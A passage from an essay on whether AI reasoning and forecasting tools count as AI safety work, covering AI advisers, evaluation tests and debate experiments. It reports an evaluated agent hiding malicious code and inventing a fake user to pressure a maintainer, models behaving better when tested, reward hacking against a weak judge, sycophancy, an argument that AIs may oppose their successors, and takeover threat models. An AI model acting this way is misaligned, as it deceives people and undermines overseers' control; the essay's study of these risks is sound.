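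Together, the filters favor methods that improve with computing power and that no company is pursuing yet. Companies will want these methods once they work, so developing them could also advance AI capabilities. Finnveden sees this danger in at least one case, recommending against research on training models with artificial data because it would be so useful for AI in general that it might do more harm than good.

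Forecasting may fail the second filter. Coefficient Giving pointed to evidence that forecasting accuracy rises with the computing power used in training, and thought that ordinary frontier models might match the best human forecasters before 2030 without special training. If so, specialised work would bring the ability somewhat sooner but make no difference after that.

In *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026), Forethought gives a further reason to doubt that today's tools will last. It argues that weak models were the main limit on the tools two years earlier, and that the main limit now is that too few people work on them. Once AI can do most of that work, anyone with enough computing power could produce strong tools quickly. The hard part would be getting people to trust the right tools and checking answers on questions where the truth is hard to establish.

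Much of today's software would then be disposable. Forethought recommends preparing for this by doing work that AI cannot easily speed up, such as collecting human judgements about what wise decisions look like, or recording researchers' discussions for later models to learn from. It also recommends getting early versions of some tools into use soon, because whichever tool comes first may keep its users.

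Finnveden suggests that even work whose techniques soon become obsolete could help indirectly. A demonstration of an impressive AI forecaster might persuade governments and AI companies to invest in better ones, to demand openness from the owners of the best ones, and to start compiling the track records they will need to decide which systems to trust. He is only half convinced, since people may judge AI by how clever it seems in general and ignore a specialised result. Such a demonstration also carries a risk, because an AI company impressed by a model's strategic judgement may use it to race harder.

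### The capabilities objection

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, raised the objection with Ben Goldhaber, who argues that trustworthy AI advisers could warn humanity against dangerous steps. Dai observes that AI systems learn much less from each example than people do and make up for it with enormous numbers of examples, which leaves them weak in fields such as philosophy, where data and feedback are scarce. He asks whether AI can come to reason well in such fields without becoming much more capable in general. If it can't, he asks what stops the people working on good reasoning from succeeding before the world is ready for it in other respects, such as alignment.

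Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks progress in understanding and progress in building are the same thing. He was replying to Abram Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, which proposes that safety researchers help cure AI of "slop", meaning plausible work with hidden errors. Byrnes argues that the main thing today's AI lacks compared with a dangerous superintelligence is the ability to form a correct and coherent understanding of any complicated subject. In his view, a cure for slop would supply that ability, so developing the cure a day sooner would also bring the danger a day closer. He adds that safety researchers who just wanted more helpful AI could hibernate for six months and wake up to it, but they would be no better off.

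Byrnes says that changing his mind would take a second bottleneck, something dangerous AI still lacks that better reasoning would not bring about sooner. He rejects the obvious candidate, computing power, because he believes the world already has far more than a superintelligence would need, though he acknowledges that plenty of people disagree. His argument also allows for modest tools such as JargonBot, which explains technical terms on the forum LessWrong. JargonBot helps safety researchers a little and has almost no chance of bringing dangerous AI closer.

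Finnveden classes AI research as building, where quick feedback reduces the need for the skills he wants to advance, whereas Byrnes expects the remaining steps in AI research to require deep understanding. Finnveden's case is stronger the more those steps consist of trying things and measuring the results.

### How much acceleration would be too much

In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls the need for defensive systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, though he warns against using it to excuse recklessness. The argument doesn't establish how fast is too fast, so anyone who uses it has to compare the protection gained with the time lost.

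Suppose useful AI forecasting would arrive in 24 months and dangerous capabilities in 30. A project brings the forecasting forward by six months and the dangerous capabilities by half a month. People then have the forecasting for 11.5 months before dangerous capabilities arrive, instead of 6, but they have only 29.5 months in total to prepare, instead of 30.

Suppose also that the forecaster makes each month of preparation more productive by a fraction *v*. Without the project, preparation adds up to 30 + 6*v* ordinary months. With it, the total is 29.5 + 11.5*v*. The project is worthwhile if 5.5*v* is more than 0.5, which means that the forecaster has to make preparation at least 9% more productive. That seems achievable, but the verdict is sensitive to the assumptions:

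| Assumption | Extra months with the forecaster | Months of preparation lost | Improvement needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5.5 | 0.5 | 9% |
| The project brings the danger forward by two months | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| A company would have released an equally good forecaster one month after the project | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Officials take a year to trust any forecaster | 0 | 0.5 | None is enough |
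| The project brings the danger forward by six months | 0 | 6 | None is enough |

The last row shows Byrnes's view. Another participant in the discussion of *Anti-Slop Interventions?* had in mind a project that speeds up helpful capabilities by three days for every one day it speeds up dangerous ones. Under the same assumptions, that project is worthwhile only if the helpful capabilities make safety work 50% more productive.

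The row about a rival company may be too harsh, because a rival that would soon have released the forecaster might have caused some of the lost half-month anyway. The arithmetic also gives all preparation equal weight. Finnveden expects benefits such as stopping one leader from making one fatal decision, and the lost weeks would hardly matter if the forecaster did that. If AI companies used the forecaster to choose their experiments, however, two weeks would underestimate the loss. Experiments could roughly measure how much a forecaster helps its users, but measuring how many weeks a project brings dangerous AI forward is much harder.

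### Replies to the objection

Demski accepts that fixing slop would probably speed up AI development. He compares it to giving a reckless teenager, who may run off a cliff, magic running shoes that sharpen perception and judgement as well as increasing speed. If a company about to build a more powerful system asks its current AI whether the safety plan is sound, Demski would much rather the AI say "I don't know" than give a convincing wrong answer. Seth Herd's *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* similarly argues that teaching models to catch their own mistakes might help alignment on balance, despite making them more capable.

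The trade depends on the leading companies listening to their own AI about whether it is safe to proceed. Demski concedes that if they do not care what it thinks, sharing with them almost anything that advances AI is a bad idea.

Another reply is that good judgement is less powerful than the objection assumes. Gooen (2025), in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, points out that organisations often succeed through a monopoly or careful attention to detail, so a 20% better strategy might raise profits by only 0.5%. A reader worried that strategic skill could be the last thing an AI needs to take over the world. Gooen answered that the skill will probably arrive gradually, and that a company with a 10% better strategist might become about 5% more effective each year. He would begin with AI advisers roughly twice as good as the best human intellectuals, give them no power to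 act, and use their advice to decide whether to go further. He thinks advisers a hundred times as good might not be safe.

This reassurance also weakens the case for the tools. If better judgement changes so little in a company, it is hard to see why it would change much in a government, and Gooen notes that leaders often ignore good advice because of ideology or conflicts of interest. Supporters who claim the benefit but dismiss the danger have to hold that avoiding catastrophe depends more on judgement than AI progress does. Gooen's examples do not establish this, though it may be true, since researchers can learn from failed experiments but not from human extinction.

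Replying to Dai, Goldhaber named three ways good reasoning might improve faster than general capability. Developers could change how AI learns, which is what Dai feared. They could pay for curated data and feedback on reasoning about fuzzy questions. Or they could use scaffolding, meaning software and procedures outside the model that elicit better reasoning from it.

Goldhaber had no examples of curated feedback ready. A large collection of expert judgements about good reasoning would also be valuable to AI companies as training data, so Forethought's advice to start collecting them immediately has the same problem. The owners could keep the collection private, but then the most widely used models would not be trained on it.

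Scaffolding is the better answer, since it leaves the underlying model unchanged. A structured debate between models, or a shared store of claims with their sources, might help a policy analyst a lot and an AI researcher very little. But scaffolding is not safe in itself. Google's Co-Scientist used extensive scaffolding to make Gemini 2.0 better at generating and testing scientific hypotheses, and developers can also train the next model on the output of a scaffolded one. Goldhaber's answer also leaves open what should happen if good reasoning arrives before alignment is ready.

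Coefficient Giving, a funder, acknowledged in its request for proposals that the projects might speed up AI by generating useful training data or giving developers new benchmarks. It still expected more good than harm because the sums were modest, the projects would mostly apply models to particular tasks rather than improve the models themselves, and the rules avoided encouraging deceptive or agentic capabilities (the ability to act independently).

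The planned total of $8–10 million is tiny compared with what AI companies spend, so the money alone could hardly change their pace. But a small budget also limits the good a programme can do, and the invented example depends on the ratio between that good and the effect on the companies' pace. Even an inexpensive idea can have a large effect. Step-by-step prompting, for example, cost almost nothing and helped lead to reasoning models.

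The focus on particular tasks is the most convincing of the three reasons. A program that traces a quotation to its source does not make the underlying model more capable. This reason is weaker for other projects that Coefficient Giving wanted to fund, such as automatically written questions for training AI forecasters, or public benchmarks that it hoped would start a "race to the top" among developers. A successful benchmark changes what companies train their models to do.

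The rule about agentic capabilities restricts what grant recipients build, but other people can still use the result. An AI agent that plans has to predict the effects of its actions, so a better forecaster could become part of a better agent. The rule still excludes the most worrying proposals. Coefficient Giving's overall judgement is believable for a portfolio of mostly fact-tracers and argument analysers, but much less so for one of mostly new training methods for forecasters.

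### Fields without quick feedback

If companies keep training models mainly on tasks that software can grade, building will get further ahead of understanding without anybody intending it. This makes Finnveden's proposal more urgent but also harder to carry out. Companies stay out of philosophy and long-range strategy because there is no standard for grading the answers, and without one, nobody else can tell whether their tools for this work are improving.

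Gooen is more hopeful. He notes that AI has improved at parts of programming that tests can't grade exactly, such as writing simple code and clear documentation. For strategy, he suggests several stand-ins for a right answer, including how well an AI predicts what experts would conclude after deliberating, and how well it plays a complex game such as Civilization 5. Another option is to have a highly trusted AI score today's advice in ten years, and ask forecasters now to predict the score. All of these could help, but none is a substitute for knowing the right answer. An AI that predicts experts perfectly will repeat their mistakes, and predictions of a future AI's scores are only as reliable as that AI's judgment.

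Finnveden proposes that researchers use forecasts of events up to a year ahead, which can soon be checked, to learn which kinds of argument tend to lead to accurate answers. They would then apply the lessons to questions about the more distant future. He wants lessons that people can understand, such as whether arguments from analogy usually work. An enormous prompt that got good results for reasons people couldn't understand would be little use, because nobody could tell whether it still worked for those more distant questions. Success would make Dai's worry more pressing, however, because companies with a reliable way to grade answers about strategy could train models on strategy much as they now train them on code.

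Finnveden's proposed experiments on human judgement carry less of this risk. One team would make an AI adviser as subtly misleading as possible, and researchers would see whether the people it advised noticed. The results would mainly concern human weaknesses and how to guard against them. A manipulator could exploit these findings, but they would be of little use to someone building a more powerful AI. The experiments would also test whether people can tell when a tool is wrong, more directly than building an accurate forecasting system would. Finnveden's reason for starting soon, published by Forethought, is that researchers may later be able to test AI on past events by withholding what came afterwards, but cannot easily do the same with people, who remember what happened.

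## Goldhaber's proposal for AI advisers that warn of danger, and the objection that this is not alignment

Ben Goldhaber's exchange with Wei Dai was about a larger plan, in which AI advisers would talk people out of the most dangerous step in AI development, an intelligence explosion. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems can do AI research, so each generation could help build a more capable one, at an increasing pace. Goldhaber argued in 2026 that trustworthy AI advisers would recognise an uncontrolled explosion as dangerous and say so, and that people could act together on that advice.

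In an earlier essay, *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber writes that AI advisers will counsel against an intelligence explosion if and only if it is dangerous, provided three conditions hold. People have to turn to AI systems for advice. The systems have to deserve that trust by using reliable methods to find out what is true. They also have to share enough common ground that people with different advisers can trust one another's reasoning. Goldhaber doesn't want anyone to build advisers that campaign for a pause, because nobody would have reason to trust a system whose developer had chosen the answer beforehand.

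Goldhaber sketches two ways the advice might work. In the first, every member of the public has an adviser. Most people learn from their advisers that they stand to lose from an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, and they realise that everyone else is hearing much the same thing, so opposition spreads quickly and openly. In the second, the advisers serve governments. Each government has a motive to sabotage the others' AI projects before a rival gets too far ahead, and a misjudged move could be catastrophic. The advisers would show every government where its moves lead and suggest equipment and institutions for verifying an agreement.

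This fills a gap in Finnveden's argument. Two governments that both fear a takeover might keep racing because neither knows the other is afraid, but if each knows the other has a competent adviser, it can infer what the other has been told.

An invented example shows when that would be enough. Two governments each choose whether to pause or race. Each values a joint pause at 10 points, racing while the other pauses at 6, a race between them at 2, and pausing while the other races at 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side pauses, pausing is the better choice when

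10*p* > 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

which is true whenever *p* is more than one in three. Advisers who raise each side's confidence in the other could therefore end the race. But if racing alone were worth 12 points instead of 6, racing would be better whatever the other side did, and confidence would not help. The advisers would then have to convince each government that the winner would lose control of its AI too. That is a claim about something that has never happened, so it is much harder to establish than what a rival has been told.

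### How the advice could go wrong

Goldhaber names three ways the plan could fail. The most direct is that AI companies could train the concern out of their models. They profit from AI development, so they have an obvious interest in advisers that don't object to it.

An adviser could also fail by being sycophantic. Goldhaber wants an adviser to behave like a good doctor, who looks after a patient's health even when the patient would prefer a different answer, and who also has duties to the public. If the head of an AI company hoped to press on, a sycophantic adviser would say that was reasonable. Competition between advisers might make this worse. *Beware epistemic collapse* argues that most users would plausibly choose AI systems that comfort them over ones that tell them difficult truths. This fits the approving ratings Claude's users gave some of its riskier conversations.

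Competing models might also give conflicting advice. Some groups would listen to cautious advisers while others raced ahead with bolder ones. In the example of the two governments, this lowers *p*. A government that doubts whether its rival's adviser recommends pausing may conclude that it should race.

One of Goldhaber's two proposals is a set of "epistemic virtue evals", which test whether a model has the reasoning habits people want in an adviser. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) gives examples. In a flip test, researchers might ask a model to judge the same safety plan twice, attributing it once to the model's own developer and once to a competitor. A fair model gives the same verdict both times. A similar test for sycophancy changes what the user seems to believe. Another test extracts every claim that a careful reader could attribute to the model and checks each against sources.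 Forethought expects few ordinary users to look up the scores, but hopes that journalists will, and that developers will train their models to improve them.

Flip tests would expose a model that favours its own maker, but not one that plays down the dangers of AI in general, because it would give the same reassuring verdict on every company's plan. Every AI company has an interest in that bias. Scoring a model's forecasts doesn't solve the problem either, since nobody can check a forecast about an intelligence explosion until it is too late to use the result. Models may also behave better during the tests than they do otherwise. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the training of models on people's ratings, warned in November 2026 that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion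 to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026).

Goldhaber also proposes a shared body of knowledge from which different models would reason. Forethought describes a similar idea called provenance tracing, in effect a fact-tracer that works on every claim, stores the results publicly and flags groups of sources that merely cite each other. Two advisers using such a record might still disagree about how likely an explosion is, but their users could see where the disagreement began. However, an error in the record would reach every adviser at once, and agreement among ten advisers that relied on the same record would not be much more convincing than the view of one.

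Even a correct warning might be hard to believe. David Mannheim has argued that AI systems have reasons to oppose building more powerful successors, since companies discard old models when they replace them. An adviser that warned against the next generation would then have a conflict of interest, and its users would struggle to tell whether the warning was honest or self-serving.

### Three reasons to deny that it is alignment

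Goldhaber assumes that the advisers are either carefully built tools or AIs that are powerful but not superhuman and at least somewhat aligned. Dai, who has described a similar route to safety, thinks it might suit people who are fairly confident about aligning near-human AI but worry about what follows. A critic would say that the plan starts only after alignment researchers have solved much of their problem.

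The best reply to this objection is that the plan requires solving only an easier part of alignment. An adviser can be far weaker than the system it warns about. It needs no power to act, and users can compare its answers with those of other advisers. But today's models don't reliably meet even this lower standard. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts Christiano's description of a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to complete a task. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and created a fake user to argue that its request was reasonable. An adviser without access to email or code would have fewer ways to cause harm, but it would still work entirely by influencing what people believe, which is what the agent tried to do to the maintainer. The plan therefore depends on alignment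 research, at least for moderately capable systems, and can't replace it.

Critics also point out that people could understand a misaligned system and still be unable to control it. Field quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, comparing human supervision of a much more intelligent AI to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". By this analogy, giving the human supervisors better information would hardly help.

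Goldhaber's supporters can answer that the warning is supposed to come before the system is built, and that nobody has to control a system that people are persuaded not to build. This answer works while stopping is still practical, but in *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Patel (2026), Christiano doubts that it would stay practical for long. Security at the leading AI companies is weak, so a company that built a very powerful system and then held it back might see it leak or be stolen. A halt would also have to last forever unless somebody learned to align such systems. Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans. Good advice could give alignment researchers more time, but it would not replace their work.

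The last part of the objection is that governments, companies and ordinary charities have reasons to pay for honest, well-informed AI advisers, because such advisers would be useful for pension policy or hospital budgets even if AI posed no danger.

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on high-impact careers, answers a version of this in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*. It expects the market to produce forecasting tools for financial trading, but sees much less commercial pressure to predict other things or to help people reason about ethics. Like Forethought, it worries that tools left to the market might arrive too late. When it wrote the profile, it knew of only a handful of projects.

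How well this reply works depends on the project. One test is whether a funder with no interest in AI takeover would pay for the same work this year. A newspaper or a city council might well pay for a fact-checker. Hardly anyone outside AI safety would pay to test whether models understate the danger of AI, and the companies that make the models have a motive not to.

The same test of models is alignment research even in the narrow sense, because it checks whether a system serves its users honestly. A shared record of claims counts as alignment only in the wider sense, because it changes what models and people can look up without changing any model's goals. The change in public opinion that Goldhaber hopes for is even further from the narrow sense, since a campaign to inform voters about a dangerous technology would be ordinary civic work if it didn't involve AI.

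### How the field classes the work

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, Arb Research's third annual survey of the field, mostly defines the field narrowly, as technical work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended effects. It leaves out strategy, resilience, indirect risks and most products, and therefore most reasoning tools.

Some of Goldhaber's plan still fits, because the review includes tests for honesty and sycophancy, and two of its headings use a wider meaning of alignment. "Aligning to context" covers attempts to fit AI to roles such as adviser within the best human practices and institutions. "Aligning what?" treats institutions that use AI, and whole economic or cultural systems, as things that people can align. The review lists 8 outputs under the first heading and 13 under the second, compared with 44 for sparse coding, a single technique for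 examining the inside of a model. These publication counts are a weak measure of importance, partly because some projects appear under several headings. They do show that the wider meaning has a small but recognised place in technical work.

Surveys of researchers are of limited help here. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. For each area, they asked whether solving its main problems would significantly reduce severe harm from AI, and whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. No area was devoted to tools for human reasoning. The closest were debate between models, in which a human judges which has the better argument, and human-AI interaction, which includes how AI may change people's decisions. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance and sociotechnical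 work (the study of technology together with the people and institutions around it), so the lack of a category for reasoning tools is not evidence of what the experts thought of them. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and many areas got just three or four ratings.

In the broader *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, carried out in February 2026 before a conference on existential risk, respondents chose up to three of 14 sub-fields that they thought most deserved significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy were chosen most often. The accompanying analysis doesn't discuss reasoning tools, but the result weakens the assumption behind the civic technology objection, because many of these leaders would prioritize work that isn't alignment research in the narrow sense.

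The 59 respondents' views may not be typical, because they had all accepted invitations to the same event. One critic guessed that the circle the event drew on represents perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. No published survey seems to have asked AI safety researchers whether reasoning tools count as alignment research, or how they rank against it, so advocates and critics who appeal to the field's opinion are guessing.

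80,000 Hours gives the clearest classification. Its list of the world's most pressing problems includes power-seeking AI as a core problem and AI-enhanced decision making as a separate "emerging priority". A footnote to the decision-making profile places tools that help researchers align models under power-seeking AI. 80,000 Hours rates work on decision-making tools "Sometimes recommended" and would like to see perhaps a few hundred more people doing it, though it notes that Forethought is more optimistic about a larger workforce. It therefore supports the work but treats it as separate from alignment and a lower priority.

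### Takeover within a few years

People who disagree about how AI would cause a catastrophe will also disagree about how much reasoning tools matter. The February survey found a similar pattern in views on spending to address the danger of takeover by misaligned AI. Respondents who thought AGI would probably arrive by 2032 leaned towards spending more, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

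Christiano is among those who expect it soon. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes Christiano's warning in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals being in charge, with people as helpless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can. He told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

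On this view, the urgent tasks are to align the systems, secure them against theft and slow their development. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September, wants the companies to stop working on algorithms "right now". Reasoning tools could still help with the slowdown. Christiano hopes governments will slow development, but doubts that companies or officials would notice in time if things began to go wrong.

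He also gives sensemaking tools a more specific role. Gibbs reports that he expects an AI resisting control to create confusion about what was happening. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether the problem was a dangerous AI, government abuse of power or misconduct by a technology company. Tools that traced reports back to their sources could help people find out. The tools could not run on that AI or a closely related one, because people would then be relying on the AI under suspicion for evidence about itself.

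The main difficulty is time. Suppose Christiano's 50% risk consists of 10 percentage points in the first year and 20 in each of the next two. A new tool that takes a year to build and another year to win officials' trust can affect only the last 20 points, even if it works perfectly. Someone who shares his fears would do better to give officials existing tools within months than to start a research programme. This example probably overstates how much a new tool could help, since Christiano expects well over 10% risk in the first year if nobody slows down.

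### A gradual loss of influence

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need them, for instance as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. People as a whole could lose control over their future even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants.

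The civic technology objection is much weaker here, because this danger would remain even if alignment in the narrow sense succeeded completely. Reasoning tools could help people notice that their influence was shrinking and agree on protections while they still had enough power to insist on them. They might have years or decades to do so, although nobody knows when it would be too late.

But better information doesn't restore bargaining power to workers whom nobody needs. The tools could also speed up the loss, because influence passes from people to machines if officials and voters leave more and more of their judgements to AI advisers. Goldhaber lists this possible slippery slope among his reasons for doubt. Someone who holds this threat model should care more than anyone else whether users can still reason without the tool after years of using it, and should prefer a less accurate adviser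 that keeps them in practice to a more accurate one that doesn't.

### Bad decisions by well-informed leaders

A third group worries mainly about the few people who will make the most important decisions. These leaders already have the best information available but may still misjudge what it means. If so, the argument from unforced errors applies, and reasoning tools could be among the most valuable things anyone can build. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building and testing such tools now, so that people are using them widely by the time an explosion is under way. If Christiano is right that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence arriving within a year, that leaves very little time to win leaders' trust.

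The conclusion changes if the leaders already understand the situation and want power for themselves, because a better forecaster would then help them get it. *AI for epistemics* mentions that elites might keep an accurate understanding for themselves and deliberately leave everyone else with a distorted one. In the February survey, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power, the strongest agreement on any risk in the survey.

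For this danger, who has the tools matters more than how good the best one is. 80,000 Hours recommends making decision-making tools widely available and equipping important institutions to use them, so that no single group gains a dangerous advantage. Legislators, courts, journalists and the public would need tools good enough to help them recognise a power grab while they could still stop it. A funder worried about this would therefore choose a cheap public fact-tracer over a superb private adviser for heads of government, while a funder worried about honest mistakes might choose the adviser.

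## Debate experiments and Ought: reasoning tools built as alignment research

Goldhaber's plan depends on people who can tell good advice from bad even when the adviser knows far more than they do. Alignment researchers have worked on the same problem since at least 2018, because developers train AI systems partly on human ratings of their answers, and a rater who cannot spot a wrong answer will reward it if it is convincing. One aim of scalable oversight is to keep such ratings reliable once AI systems are more capable than the raters. Its methods can also serve as reasoning tools, since whatever helps a rater recognize a bad answer might also help a civil servant.

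### How debate should work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one of the main methods in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making statements for their own answer or against the other's.
3. A judge, who may know much less than either system, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
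4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so both systems learn to win.

The method relies on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose a judge must decide whether a 300-page contract lets a company cancel without penalty, but has no time to read it. One system says yes and quotes clause 14. The other replies that clause 212 overrides clause 14 in the first year. The judge now has two clauses to read instead of 300 pages. If lies are usually this easy to expose, honesty is the winning strategy, and two well-trained debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can while looking for anything the other has missed.

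But lies may not be so easy to expose. A dishonest debater could spread a false case over so many steps that an honest one can't find the error. It could also learn which mistakes judges tend to make and exploit them. In one early experiment, debaters helped a simple program recognise handwritten digits when it could see only a few pixels of each. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) called such results promising but asked whether the claim would hold for statements that are hard to check, and whether people could judge debaters who were better than them at persuasion and deception.

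### The first experiments with people

To test debate, researchers need questions that they can answer and the judges can't. Many asked about long stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. For comparison, they often let other judges question a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, right or wrong, an arrangement called consultancy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the early results as mixed. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer questions about the stories. In 2023, Michael and colleagues got better results with skilled human debaters, but not with GPT-4 debaters. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had AI systems debate the stories, and human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found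 that when the debaters had no text hidden from the judges, AI judges who heard a debate did not reliably beat those who answered without one.

Debate may therefore help mainly by letting a system share facts that the judge lacks, which a good search engine can also do. Debate would add more if it could change the mind of someone who already believed the wrong answer, and two later experiments tested whether it could.

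### Judges who already hold an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate between two AIs with advice from a single AI on claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. The judges were 68 people in the United States, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and half of whom doubted it. Each judge called a claim true or false, went through three rounds with either the two debaters or the adviser, and then answered again. GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser. It had sources to cite, and judges could ask it questions. The results cover 448 sessions of each kind.

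Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on technologies that few people know well, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. They first asked each person a general question about a technology, such as whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then offered two more specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and that it funded research into them and gave up. People chose one, read a debate in which each side took three short turns, and chose again. In the two most relevant of the experiment's five versions, 92 people read a debate and 80 questioned a single adviser.

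The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: mainstream views | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Rahman and colleagues: sceptical views | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| Carro and colleagues: right about the technology in general | 62% | 70% | 60% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues: wrong about the technology in general | 20% | 44% | 38% | 34% |

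Across all of Rahman and colleagues' judges, debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while the single adviser left it roughly unchanged. Debate's advantage was clear only among judges with mainstream views, and among sceptics it was small enough to be due to chance.

In the other experiment, debate raised overall accuracy from 41% to 58%. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only four went the other way, so the debates moved people towards the truth. But 58% is not clearly better than guessing between two options, and people who started with the wrong idea of the technology were still wrong more than half the time. The group with a single adviser finished at 49%, but with groups this small, that gap could also be due to chance. The researchers also wrote the statements without having specialists check them. One of the "true" general statements was that 3D printing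 has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ.

Judges might have improved because they weighed the arguments, or because they deferred to whoever argued better. Rahman and colleagues' sessions with a single adviser illustrate deference. Of all the judges, 84% ended up right when the adviser argued for the right answer, and 63% ended up wrong when it argued for the wrong one. About half of those who began with the right answer gave it up when the adviser argued against it.

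Deference of this kind cannot easily explain the gains from debate. The same model argued both sides, so judges who followed fluent arguments should have moved towards falsehood about as often as towards truth. However, an earlier paper by Carro's group, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), found that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held, even though their arguments against their own beliefs scored higher for clarity and relevance. If this explains the honest debaters' advantage, it could disappear when the model sincerely believes something false or has had a lot of training in deception.

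Debate also produced less false confidence. In Carro and colleagues' study, a single adviser raised judges' confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, while their accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised confidence from 58 to 68, and accuracy also rose. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes, so lower is better. A judge who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after hearing a single adviser, which is worse than that baseline, and 0.231 after a debate, which is only slightly better.

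When Carro and colleagues let small groups of judges discuss a debate they had read, the judges' confidence rose again but their accuracy did not. Combining the separate votes of three people who had read the same debate worked better, giving the right answer 62.5% of the time. This suggests that a public body using debates to inform a panel would do well to collect the members' votes before they talk.

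Both experiments made the task easier than it would be in real use, because one debater always argued for the right answer. Two copies of a model may share a mistake, and then the judge hears no objection to it. The experiments also give little evidence about whether judges learned anything they could use later. In another version of Carro and colleagues' experiment, 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same technology. They got 58% right, which could again be luck.

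Good sources might influence people's beliefs as much as a debate does. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Shi and colleagues in which debates between AI personas shifted people's beliefs no more than a conventional display of search results, although the debates gave some protection to people strongly prone to bias. More comparisons like this would help builders of reasoning tools, and Finnveden's essay for Forethought recommends experiments on which kinds of argument lead people to the truth.

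### Debate without people

Human judges are too slow and expensive to rate every answer during training, so developers may use a weaker AI system as the judge. It is unclear whether debate helps such judges. When Carro and colleagues tested AI judges without giving them a prior opinion, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Rahman and colleagues had better results with GPT-4o, which they gave the background and beliefs of their human judges. It reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the humans.

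Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) went further in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* and used debate to train a model. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting the grader's mistakes instead of doing the task well. The researchers trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging whether its final answers were right. The stronger model learned to write wrong solutions that fooled the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. The researchers then had the stronger model also play a critic, which tried to persuade the judge that the solution was wrong. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the model was trained on the correct answers.

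The critic also cheated in early runs by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though they acknowledge that the limit also keeps the critic from explaining difficult points properly. Sceptics of debate had predicted that a persuasive debater could learn to exploit its judge's preferences, and a human judge who favoured long answers might have been just as easy to exploit.

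This work is alignment research even in the narrow sense, because it concerns what training teaches a model to aim for. But no people took part, so it doesn't show whether anyone can judge better for themselves. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, likewise say that they study debate as a way to label training data, "not mainly as human assistance". The capabilities objection also applies, since Kenton and colleagues' method made a model better at mathematics. An alignment researcher can accept that drawback more easily than the builder of a forecasting tool can, because the improvement came from making the grading harder to cheat.

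Debate may also stop working when it matters most, which is when the AI system is far more capable than its overseer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal cite a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but all four failed more often as that gap grew.

### Ought and factored cognition

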